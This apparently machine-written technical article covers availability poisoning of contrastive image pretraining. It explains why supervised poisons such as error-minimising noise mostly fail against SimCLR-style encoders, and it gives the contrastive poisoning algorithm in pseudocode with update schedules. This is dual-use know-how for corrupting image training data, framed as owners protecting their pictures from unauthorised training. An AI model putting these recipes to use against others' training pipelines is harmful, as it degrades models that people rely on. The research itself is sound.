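# Poisoning contrastive image pretraining through the alignment of augmented views

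## Contrastive pretraining and availability attacks

Contrastive learning trains an image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector, without using labels. The encoder learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same picture. An availability attack changes training data to lower a model's accuracy on all clean test data, usually by adding a faint pattern of noise, the poison, to each training image. Researchers first developed such attacks on neural networks against supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled images, and the attacks greatly reduce their accuracy. The same poisoned images can leave a contrastive encoder almost unharmed. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) tested one such poison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs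 in ten classes. A supervised classifier trained on the poisoned images classified 19.9% of clean test images correctly. With features from SimCLR, a contrastive algorithm, trained on the same images, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 91.8% when the training images were not poisoned.

### How contrastive pretraining works

SimCLR is the easiest of the contrastive algorithms to lay out step by step. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe one round of training roughly as follows:

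1. Draw a batch of $N$ images and make two augmented views of each, meaning copies that random cropping, flipping and recolouring have altered. The two views of one image form a positive pair. For any given pair, the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch serve as negatives.
2. Pass every view through the encoder, typically a ResNet (a common type of image network), to get its feature vector.
3. Pass the feature vector through a small extra network, the projection head, and scale the output to length one.
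4. Compute a loss that falls when positive pairs lie close together and negatives lie far away, then adjust both networks to lower it.

After many rounds, the trainer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. The process uses no labels until someone applies the encoder to a task or measures how good it is. The usual measure is the linear probe, in which the experimenter freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on its features with labelled images, and reports the accuracy on test images. A linear classifier only computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the largest, so it cannot make up for features that carry little information about the class.

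The loss in step 4 is InfoNCE. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analyse it in a form that can be rearranged as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{(s_i-s_+)/\tau}\right)\right], \qquad s_+ = f(x)^\top f(x^+), \quad s_i = f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one image, and $x_1^-,\dots,x_M^-$ are the $M$ negatives. The function $f$ is the encoder together with its projection head. Its outputs have length one, so $s_+$ is the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of the two views, $s_i$ is the similarity between $x$ and the $i$-th negative, and both range from $-1$ to $1$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over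 random draws of images and views.

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the expression is the ordinary loss of a classifier that has to pick $x^+$ out of $M+1$ candidates. A batch of 512 images gives 1,022 negatives. An encoder that gave every image the same features could only pick at random, so its loss would be $\ln 1023$, about 6.9. If every positive pair matched perfectly and every negative were orthogonal to $x$, the loss at $\tau = 0.5$ would be about 4.9. The loss therefore penalises an encoder that collapses to a single output, even though such an encoder makes all positive pairs agree.

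Wang and Isola separate the two pressures at work here and give each a formula of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\left[\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert_2^{\alpha}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(z)\rVert_2^2}\right]$$

Alignment averages the distance between the features of a positive pair, after raising that distance to a power $\alpha > 0$. Uniformity compares the features of $x$ with those of an independently drawn sample $z$. The uniformity loss becomes more negative as features spread out over the unit sphere, and the constant $t > 0$ sets how quickly the penalty for closeness fades with distance. Both $\alpha$ and $t$ are commonly 2. The collapsed encoder scores 0 on both losses, which is the best possible alignment and the worst possible uniformity.

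The link to InfoNCE is a theorem. As $M$ grows without limit, the loss minus $\log M$ converges to a sum of two terms. If $s_-$ is the cosine similarity between $x$ and a randomly drawn negative $x^-$, the sum is

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_+]}{\tau} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\left[e^{s_-/\tau}\right]\right]$$

An encoder minimises the first term if and only if it is perfectly aligned. Perfectly uniform encoders, where they exist, minimise the second. No encoder can achieve both on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment maps all views of an image to one point and so leaves only as many points as there are images, which means training has to compromise between alignment and uniformity.

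Neither term refers to what the image shows. The alignment term falls whenever two views get matching features, regardless of which image properties produce the match. The augmentations determine which properties the views can be matched on.

### Augmentations, strong and mild

Contrastive training is prone to shortcuts even when nobody has poisoned the data. A shortcut is an easy signal that lets the network lower its training loss without learning the image's content. Chen and colleagues found a likely one when they trained with random crops alone. Most patches of one photograph share a similar spread of colours, and a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell images apart. They conjectured that the network was using the histogram instead of learning about objects. Random recolouring removes much of this signal. He, Fan and colleagues found another shortcut in batch normalisation,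 a layer that rescales each image's features using statistics of the whole batch. Those statistics apparently revealed which views belonged together, and shuffling the images between processors fixed the problem.

The standard remedy is to augment heavily. The table compares SimCLR's default augmentation settings with the milder ones that *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) uses for supervised training on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels.

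| Augmentation | Contrastive pretraining | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | 8% to 100% of the area, stretched back to full size | Pad by 4 pixels, then crop to the original size |
| Horizontal flip | Half the time | At random |
| Shift in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | 80% of the time | None |
| Conversion to grey | 20% of the time | None |
| Gaussian blur | Half the time (often left out on CIFAR-10) | None |

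Stronger colour augmentation can help contrastive learning while hurting supervised learning. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Chen and colleagues raised the strength of the colour changes from one eighth of the default to the full default. SimCLR's probe accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a supervised network with the same augmentations fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. This matters for poisoning because the noise is added to the pixels before augmentation, so a contrastive victim crops, recolours and sometimes greys it along with the image.

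### Four algorithms

Most poisoning experiments use some or all of four algorithms, which differ mainly in how they prevent collapse.

**SimCLR** takes its negatives from the current batch and runs both views through the same encoder. It works best with large batches. Chen and colleagues used up to 8,192 images per batch, which gives 16,382 negatives per pair.

**MoCo** uses a queue of feature vectors from recent batches as its negatives, so the number of negatives does not depend on batch size. These vectors are computed by the momentum encoder, a slowly changing copy of the main encoder. Its parameters $\theta_k$ are updated by $\theta_k \leftarrow m\theta_k + (1-m)\theta_q$, where $\theta_q$ are the main encoder's parameters and $m$ is close to one (0.999 by default in the original version). The poisoning papers generally use version 2, from *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive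 Learning* (2020), which adds SimCLR's projection head and stronger augmentation.

**BYOL** (*Bootstrap Your Own Latent*; Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) uses no negatives. It trains one network to predict, from one view of an image, the output that a momentum encoder gives for the other view. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and that output after both are scaled to length one.

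**SimSiam** also drops the momentum encoder. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that treating one branch's output as a constant when computing the gradient was enough to keep the encoder from collapsing. Without that step, probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance level.

Only SimCLR and MoCo are strictly contrastive, because BYOL and SimSiam never push the representations of different images apart. Papers on poisoning call all four methods contrastive, which is reasonable for their purposes because all four train the encoder to align two views of the same image.

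### What an availability attack may change

The party who alters the data is normally its owner, or someone acting for the owner, and the "victim" is whoever trains on it without permission. This reverses the usual language of attack and defence, and Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, call the person adding the noise the defender. Their example is someone who wants to post a selfie that looks normal to friends but is useless for training a face recogniser. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, suggest that a social media firm could treat its users' pictures before showing them, to protect privacy and keep competitors from profiting by scraping. He, Zha and Katabi add owners of specialised collections, such as a hospital that shares pathology slides.

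These papers make largely the same assumptions about the data owner. The owner can change pixel values once, before release, but leaves the labels unchanged. The owner does not control the victim's network, its initial weights or its training procedure, and may not know which algorithm the victim will choose. Most experiments let the owner poison every training image, which is a generous assumption because a scraper may already have older, clean copies.

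The noise must also be too faint to notice. If $\delta$ is the poison added to an image, the constraint is $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than the budget $\epsilon$. The usual budget is 8/255, so each pixel's red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 255, may each change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Random noise of that size does little. Fowl and colleagues found that adding it to the CIFAR-10 training images lowered a supervised network's test accuracy from 94.6% to 90.5%, so a successful poison depends on the pattern of its noise.

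To measure an attack's success against a supervised victim, researchers train the victim on the poisoned images and test it on clean ones. A contrastive victim also needs labelled images for the linear probe, and papers differ on where these come from. He, Zha and Katabi use a clean probe, trained on unaltered images, which shows whether the encoder can still extract class information from such images. Wang, Zhu and Gao prefer a poisoned probe, trained on the poisoned images, arguing that an unauthorised collector has nothing else. Both probes are tested on clean images, so a low score on a poisoned probe can mean that the encoder is bad, but it can also mean that the classifier learned from poisoned features that differ from clean ones.

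### Two recipes for poisoning supervised training

What the owner would like to solve is a problem with another problem nested inside it. Let $F(x;\theta)$ be the victim's classifier with parameters $\theta$, let $y$ be the label of image $x$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the classification loss. The owner wants the noise that makes the loss on fresh clean images as large as possible, given that the victim will choose $\theta$ to fit the poisoned training set:

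$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\right] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

Solving this directly would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through an entire training run for each small adjustment of the noise, which takes too much computation for a deep network. The two basic methods solve easier problems instead, one by lowering the training loss and the other by raising it.

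Error-minimising noise comes from Huang and colleagues. The owner trains a stand-in network and the noise together, and both lower the same loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta),y)\right]$$

In practice the owner updates the network for a few steps, then holds it still and updates the noise, and repeats until the network's error on the noisy images is small. Each noise update moves every pixel value a fixed distance $\alpha$ in whichever direction reduces the loss:

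$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\left(x' - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}(F(x';\theta),y)\right)\right)$$

where $x'$ is the current poisoned image and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any change that has gone over budget. The noise can be sample-wise, with a separate perturbation for each image, or class-wise, with one perturbation shared by every image of a class. Class-wise noise gives the victim's network a pattern that predicts the label by itself. For the sample-wise kind, Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation: an image whose loss is already near zero contributes almost nothing to training. On CIFAR-10 the sample-wise noise cut a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 94.8% to 19.9%, and the class-wise noise brought it to 16.4%.

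Error-maximising noise is an older tool put to a new use. An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation that makes an already trained network misclassify it. Fowl and colleagues train a network on clean data, fix its parameters at $\theta^*$, and compute adversarial examples for the whole training set:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i)$$

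A class-targeted variant instead minimises $\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),g(y_i))$, where $g$ maps each class to a different one. The poisoned images keep their original labels, so a picture labelled "hen" carries faint features that a network associates with ostriches, and the victim network learns to connect those features with hens. Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling the poisoned images with the crafting network's wrong predictions. Networks trained on the relabelled set did almost as well as those trained on clean data.

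With the original labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Huang and colleagues had reported that sample-wise error-maximising noise did not stop a network from learning. The conflict may be due to how the two groups made their noise. Huang and colleagues took 20 gradient steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues took 250 and also computed gradients through the augmentations. On ImageNet, the untargeted noise reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, and the class-targeted noise reduced it to 1.5%.

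Both recipes need the label $y$ to compute the noise, and the resulting patterns often cluster by class. The InfoNCE loss does not use $y$. The attack by He, Zha and Katabi, contrastive poisoning, keeps the error-minimising recipe but replaces $\mathcal{L}$ with a contrastive loss.

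## Why poisons made for supervised training mostly fail on contrastive learners

Most poisons made for supervised training add noise that predicts an image's label. A classifier's training loss falls whenever the network outputs the right class, whatever evidence it uses, so the network can fit the training set from the noise alone while learning little about the pictures. It then fails on clean images, which lack the noise. A contrastive encoder instead learns to match two views of the same image, and noise that reveals the class has little effect on this training.

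### Noise that predicts the label

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, tested whether the label can be predicted from the noise. They took the noise from several attacks on CIFAR-10, gave each perturbation the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on the noise alone. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising noise and class-targeted error-maximising noise, and 91.5% on untargeted error-maximising noise. It reached only 49.9% on the clean images, so the class is much easier to predict from the noise than from the image.

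That leaves open whether a readable label is enough to ruin training. To find out, Yu and colleagues made noise without looking at any image or training any network:

1. Pick a different corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, and scatter random points around it, one for each image of the class.
2. Arrange the numbers of each point in a coarse grid, and enlarge every number into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.
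3. Shrink the result to a typical change of 6/255 per pixel value and add it to the image.

A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 13.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.7% when trained without the noise. Making the noise took under three seconds, while error-minimising noise took about an hour. The patches in step 2 matter because when every pixel had its own random value, ordinary cropping and flipping kept the noise from working, and test accuracy stayed high.

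The shortcut account has gaps even for supervised learners. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier trained on poisoned images still classifies over 30% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the accuracy of deep networks can fall to 10%. It also reports that autoregressive noise, an effective poison, is harder for a linear classifier to separate by class than clean images are. Autoregressive noise fails against SimCLR too, so linear separability cannot be the reason these poisons fail.

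### Results without labels

In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained supervised and contrastive learners on the same poisoned images. Error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 cut a supervised network's accuracy from 93.8% to 14.7%, but SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 89.8%. MoCo lost 0.7 points, and SimSiam rose from 90.6% to 91.4%. On CIFAR-100, the supervised network dropped from 74.5% to 5.2% and SimCLR from 63.7% to 62.0%.

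BYOL gives the same result. He, Zha and Katabi measured 91.6% accuracy on images with error-minimising noise, compared with 92.2% on clean ones. Random noise within the same budget brought BYOL down to 90.7% and SimCLR to 90.4%, so error-minimising noise did slightly less harm than random noise.

Wang, Zhu and Gao ran the broadest comparison, testing SimCLR on CIFAR-10 against ten label-based attacks and three error-maximising ones. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, independently repeated several of these tests and also trained supervised networks on the same data. The table's first column of numbers comes from Wang, Zhu and Gao, and the other two come from Huang, Styborski and colleagues. All figures are percentages of clean test images classified correctly.

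| Poison | SimCLR | SimCLR, repeat | Supervised, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
| Error-minimising noise | 89.0 | 88.5 | 32.5 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 88.6 | 86.7 | 18.9 |
| Synthetic separable noise | 90.6 | 88.9 | 21.5 |
| Autoregressive noise | 88.8 | 86.9 | 11.0 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 86.7 | 87.8 | 27.2 |
| DeepConfuse | 86.1 | – | – |
| Neural tangent attack | 86.9 | – | – |
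| Game-theoretic noise | 88.8 | – | – |
| Entangled features | 87.5 | – | – |
| Hypocritical noise | 86.9 | – | – |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 48.4 | 75.8 | 12.5 |
| Error-maximising, untargeted | 41.5 | – | – |
| Error-maximising, self-ensemble | 37.3 | – | – |

The ten label-based attacks leave SimCLR's accuracy between 86.1% and 90.6%. Their designs differ widely, from a network trained to generate the noise (DeepConfuse) to a change of one pixel per image. Entangled features, one of the ten, are weak evidence because Zhu and colleagues class them as ineffective against ordinary supervised training as well. Error-maximising noise is the clear exception, though its measured effect varies considerably between papers.

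The failure also appears with larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Huang, Styborski and colleagues found that robust error-minimising noise cut supervised accuracy from 77.7% to 14.2%, but cut SimCLR's accuracy only from 71.0% to 65.3%.

### The loss does not use labels

He, Zha and Katabi give the simplest explanation. Supervised poisons cluster by class because the classification loss rewards anything that predicts the class. Contrastive pretraining uses no labels, so noise that predicts them does not directly lower the contrastive loss.

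Contrastive pretraining uses no labels, but the linear probe does. Wang, Zhu and Gao trained their probe on the poisoned images. If the encoder's features had retained a strong trace of the noise, the probe could have relied on it as a supervised classifier does, and accuracy on clean images would have collapsed. Accuracy stayed at 89.0% for error-minimising noise, which suggests that the encoder had discarded most of the pattern. The lack of a reason to learn the pattern does not by itself explain why the encoder would discard it.

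Even under a supervised loss, these poisons lose much of their effect when the encoder's early layers are fixed. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on poisoned CIFAR-10 images while keeping some layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed. With no layers fixed, error-minimising noise held accuracy to 18.5%. Fixing the first two of the four blocks raised accuracy to 64.9%, and for autoregressive noise the same change raised it from 13.9% to 79.3%. The poisons apparently need early layers that can adapt to the noise. A linear probe on a frozen encoder is an extreme case, since none of the encoder's layers can adapt.

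It would also be wrong to say that a label-free loss is indifferent to classes. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives a bound for a close relative of InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label-free}}(f) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{class-aware}}(f) + \log\left(1+\frac{n_{\max}e^2}{N-n_{\max}}\right)$$

The class-aware loss leaves out negatives from the image's own class. $N$ is the number of training images, and $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest class. The extra term is about 0.60 with ten equal classes and about 0.07 with a hundred. An encoder that does well on the class-aware loss must therefore do nearly as well on the label-free one. A pattern that marks the class could still help with contrastive training if it survived the augmentations.

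### Augmentation removes the pattern

Huang, Styborski and colleagues argue that a contrastive encoder has to match differently altered views of an image, so it ignores any noise that the alterations distort or hide.

The standard conversion to grey, for example, computes $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$ from a pixel's red, green and blue values. Suppose a poison raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4 across a patch. The grey value changes by $8 \times 0.299 - 4 \times 0.587$, or about 0.04 on a scale of 255, so the pattern practically vanishes. SimCLR greys each view independently one time in five, so in 32% of positive pairs exactly one view is grey. An encoder that relied on this colour pattern would fail to match those pairs. Colour shifts are more frequent, altering at least one view in 96% of pairs.

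The best evidence comes from an experiment by Wang, Zhu and Gao. They computed error-minimising noise with an ordinary supervised loss, labels included, but augmented the images while computing it, so that the noise had to keep working after augmentation. Then they varied which augmentations they used and trained SimCLR on the results:

| Augmentations used while making the noise | SimCLR accuracy (%) |
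|---|---|
| None of the three below | 83.5 |
| Cropping with resizing | 88.7 |
| Colour shifts | 79.4 |
| Conversion to grey | 58.7 |
| All three | 52.4 |

Most of the damage came from making the noise survive conversion to greyscale. The noise was made without a contrastive loss, so noise built entirely from labels can badly hurt a contrastive learner once it survives the augmentations. The noise that succeeds has finer, more complicated patterns. Wang, Zhu and Gao attribute this to the greyscale conversion, which they say suppresses the smooth, low-frequency patterns that supervised poisons tend to use.

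Removing the pattern also protects supervised learners. Huang, Styborski and colleagues converted poisoned images to greyscale and compressed them heavily as JPEGs before training a supervised network on them. For images poisoned with error-minimising noise, this raised accuracy from 32.5% to 82.1%. Clean images treated the same way gave 82.4%, so the treatment removed almost all of the attack's effect. Because it combined greying with compression, we cannot tell from this result how much greying contributed.

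CUDA is a supervised poison that survives contrastive augmentation. It blurs all images of a class with the same random filter. The blur affects the whole image, and cropping, flipping and colour changes do not remove it. Huang, Styborski and colleagues found that CUDA reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 66.6%. CUDA does not keep to the 8/255 budget and can visibly degrade the image, so the comparison with faint noise is imperfect. Still, the result shows that a signal shared by a whole class can substantially harm contrastive pretraining.

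### Knowing the class does not identify the image

A pattern that reveals only the class may help the encoder little, even if it survives augmentation. InfoNCE makes the encoder pick out the other view of the same image from a set of candidates, and many of those candidates belong to the same class.

Take the batch of 512 images from the earlier calculation, now divided evenly among 10 classes:

- An encoder that has to guess among all 1,023 candidates has a loss of $\ln 1023 \approx 6.93$, as before.
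- An encoder that knows only the class can rule out the other nine classes. About 101 candidates remain, so its loss is about $\ln 101 \approx 4.6$.
- An encoder that detects a signal unique to the image can pick the right match every time, and its loss can reach 0.

Class information therefore removes about a third of the loss. To remove the rest, the encoder has to distinguish an image from about fifty others of its class, and if the noise does not help with that, the encoder has to use the content of the picture itself.

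This calculation assumes an idealised loss with a low temperature, in which a better match can count for arbitrarily more than a worse one. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so at ordinary temperatures even perfect features leave some loss. Suppose matching features have similarity 1 and all others have similarity 0. For the same batch the numbers become:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Loss with class information only | Loss with a signal unique to the image | Share of the possible reduction that class information gives |
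|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised limit | 4.62 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 4.62 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 4.67 | 2.07 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 76% |

Wang, Zhu and Gao trained SimCLR with batches of 512 and a temperature of 0.5. With those settings, a reliable class signal would give about three quarters of the reduction available in this simple model. The argument is therefore much weaker for their experiments than it appears from the idealised numbers.

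This explanation does not apply to BYOL and SimSiam, which have no negatives. In these algorithms, two views of a dog image count as a perfect match even if every other dog image has the same features. Error-minimising noise still fails against both. Augmentation is the more likely reason, and it is probably the main reason the noise fails against SimCLR too.

The class argument better explains why some contrastive poisons work better than others. He, Zha and Katabi built poisons that survive augmentation, using either a separate pattern for each image or a shared pattern for each class. Against SimCLR, separate patterns reduced accuracy to 44.9%, while shared ones reduced it only to 68.0%. MoCo, which also uses negatives, showed a smaller difference in the same direction (55.1% and 61.9%). Against BYOL, which uses no negatives, shared patterns did slightly more harm than separate ones (56.9%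 and 59.6%). These results would be expected if negatives are the reason class information is insufficient, although the gap for BYOL is small and the algorithms differ in other ways.

Supervised sample-wise noise gives each image its own perturbation, which could in principle identify the image as well as its class. Ren and colleagues found that error-minimising perturbations look alike within a class. But when they moved each one to another image of the same class, supervised accuracy rose from 15.9% to 30.7%, so the noise is partly fitted to its image. The SimCLR results suggest that this image-specific signal does not survive augmentation well enough to be useful.

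### Why error-maximising noise is an exception

Error-maximising attacks also use labels, but they do great damage in Wang, Zhu and Gao's tests. Of the three, the self-ensemble attack harmed SimCLR the most. It computes adversarial examples against several saved versions of a network from one training run. It also reduced accuracy to 35.8% for MoCo, 42.8% for BYOL and 36.7% for SimSiam.

The difference probably comes from what the noise contains. Error-minimising noise can be any pattern that a network can easily associate with a label. Error-maximising noise has to change the output of a network already trained on real photographs, so it consists of faint features that the network uses to recognise other classes. A contrastive encoder trained on photographs may well learn similar features, since they also help match two views of an image.

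These features seem to survive greying. Wang, Zhu and Gao varied the augmentations for targeted error-maximising noise as they had for error-minimising noise. SimCLR's accuracy was 52.3% with none of the three augmentations and 52.0% with greying alone, whereas greying had changed accuracy by nearly 25 points for error-minimising noise. Cropping had more effect, lowering accuracy to 44.9%.

When the encoder keeps the planted features, the probe can learn to associate them with the wrong labels. Fowl and colleagues explained the supervised attack this way, saying that a network learns to connect ostrich features with the label "hen". A linear probe trained on the same images could make the same connection and then mistake clean ostriches for hens, even without serious damage to the encoder. Wang, Zhu and Gao found evidence for this account. When they replaced the poisoned probe with a clean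 one, error-maximising attacks did less damage, and they concluded that the encoder still extracted useful information from clean images. They also found that poisoned and clean features differed more under these attacks than under the ten that failed.

The size of the exception depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, untargeted error-maximising noise hurt SimCLR more than the supervised learner it was designed for, cutting SimCLR's accuracy from 63.9% to 11.1% and the supervised network's from 77.4% to 42.7%. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes and somewhat larger images, the targeted version cut supervised accuracy from 66.2% to 11.5% but SimCLR's only from 55.3% to 48.9%.

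## How a contrastive poison is computed

Noise that ruins contrastive pretraining has to survive strong augmentation. Against algorithms with negatives, it helps if the noise marks both the individual image and its class. Contrastive poisoning (CP), which He, Zha and Katabi presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, uses optimisation to produce noise with both properties. The data owner trains an encoder on the poisoned images and keeps adjusting the noise to lower the encoder's contrastive loss. Patterns that cropping or greying destroys do not lower the loss, so the adjustments move the noise away from them. Ren and colleagues call the same method UCL, for "unlearnable contrastive learning".

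### The objective

The owner's real aim is an encoder with poor features, but pursuing it directly takes too much computation, as it does with supervised victims. CP solves an easier problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\{x_i\}_{i=1}^{B}}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\left(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}_{i=1}^{B}\right)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the encoder with its projection head, $x_1,\dots,x_B$ are the images in a batch, and $\delta_i$ is the poison on image $x_i$. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ depends on which algorithm the owner expects the victim to use. It is InfoNCE for SimCLR and MoCo, and the squared distance between prediction and target for BYOL.

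This is the error-minimising recipe of Huang and colleagues with a contrastive loss in place of the classification loss. The formula no longer uses the label $y$, so an owner can poison unlabelled images. The loss is computed over a whole batch because a contrastive loss compares images with each other. In SimCLR with a batch of 512, the noise on one image affects the similarity between that image's two views and their similarity to the 1,022 views of other images. The optimisation can therefore lower the loss by making the two views more alike or by making them less like the views of other images. BYOL has no negatives, so only the first option is available.

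The objective does not include accuracy. The owner hopes that an encoder that can match views by their noise will learn little about the pictures.

### Alternating between encoder and noise

Both minimisations lower the same loss, and the owner takes turns between them. In outline:

```
initialise the encoder θ and the noise δ
repeat T times:
    repeat T_θ times:                  # update the encoder
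        draw a batch of images
        compute L_CL on augmented views of x_i + δ_i
        θ ← θ − η_θ · gradient of L_CL with respect to θ
    repeat T_δ times:                  # update the noise
        draw a batch of images
        repeat T_p times:
            compute L_CL on augmented views of x_i + δ_i
            δ_i ← δ_i − η_δ · sign(gradient of L_CL with respect to δ_i)
            clip every value of δ_i to the range from −ε to ε
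release x_i + δ_i for every image
```

The noise is updated by projected gradient descent, using the same signed step that produces supervised error-minimising noise. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel with a tiny influence on the loss moves as far as one with a large influence. He, Zha and Katabi set the step size $\eta_\delta$ to 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a noise value that starts at 0 can reach the limit of 8 in ten steps. If a step would take a value from 7.6 to 8.4, clipping sets it to 8.

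By alternating between encoder and noise updates, the owner fits the noise to an encoder at many stages of training. Fitting it only to a fully trained encoder would leave out the earlier stages, but the victim starts from random weights, and the noise has to be easy to learn from then on. Alternating probably also creates some feedback, because once a pattern helps a little, the encoder learns to detect it, and the next noise update can strengthen it.

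### One pattern per image or one per class

CP comes in a sample-wise version, with one perturbation per image, and a class-wise version, with one per class. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the sample-wise version sets 3,072 numbers per image, or about 154 million for the whole training set. The class-wise version sets only 30,720, but the owner needs labels to know which perturbation to add to each image. The loss does not use labels in either version.

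The two versions need different schedules. For sample-wise noise, He, Zha and Katabi run 600 rounds. Each round has 100 encoder updates and 100 batches of noise updates, with five steps per batch. A hundred batches of 512 cover the 50,000 training images about once, so the noise on each image is updated roughly 3,000 times.

Class-wise noise is computed over 200 rounds, each with 20 encoder updates and 20 noise batches, with a single step per batch. About 51 images in a batch of 512 belong to any one class, and all of them contribute to the gradient of that class's pattern. The pattern therefore changes quickly, and the turns are kept short to avoid fitting it too closely to the encoder's current state. An earlier version of the paper gives 200 rounds for sample-wise noise and 600 for class-wise noise, so the number of rounds needed to reproduce the attack is uncertain.

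Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) point out in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* that a victim can remove class-wise noise by averaging the images within a class. Averaging blurs together the contents of thousands of different pictures, but the noise they all share stays clear enough to estimate and subtract.

### Gradients through the augmentations

The encoder receives a cropped and recoloured copy of the poisoned image, while the owner has to adjust the noise on the original. He, Zha and Katabi name two technical steps as important to the attack, and one of them is to carry the gradient back through the augmentations. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the random augmentations that produce the views $v_1 = a_1(x+\delta)$ and $v_2 = a_2(x+\delta)$, the chain rule gives

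$$\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L} = J_1^\top\,\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal{L} + J_2^\top\,\nabla_{v_2}\mathcal{L}$$

where the matrix $J_1$ records how much each pixel value of the first view changes when a pixel value of the original changes, and $J_2$ does the same for the second view.

The simplest case is a brightness change, which multiplies every pixel value by a random factor $r$. The view is then $r(x+\delta)$, and its derivative with respect to the noise is $r$. A poison value of 8 becomes 11.2 in a view with $r = 1.4$ and 4 in a view with $r = 0.5$. Suppose these are the two views of one image, with no other changes, and the loss has derivative $+1$ at some pixel of the first view and $-2$ at the same pixel of the second. The gradient for the noise at that pixel is $1.4 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 0.4$, so the owner should lower the noise value. If the owner ignored the brightness factors,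 the result would be $1 - 2 = -1$, and the owner would raise the value instead.

Greyscale matters more. Suppose the loss has derivatives $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ with respect to a pixel's three (equal) values in the grey view. Because the conversion weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, the derivatives with respect to the original colours are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial R} = 0.299\,(g_1+g_2+g_3),\quad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial G} = 0.587\,(g_1+g_2+g_3),\quad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = 0.114\,(g_1+g_2+g_3)$$

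The gradient from a grey view has the same sign for red, green and blue, so it pushes all three in the same direction. This changes the image's lightness, which the next conversion to grey will preserve.

Suppose $g_1 = 3$, $g_2 = -2$ and $g_3 = 1$. Their sum is 2, so the loss falls if the pixel gets darker. The correct step lowers each colour, and therefore the grey value, by 0.8. If the owner skipped the conversion and used the three derivatives directly, the step would lower red and blue but raise green. The grey value would then rise by about 0.14 when it should fall. An owner who made this mistake at every step would keep adding the kind of colour patterns that greying removes.

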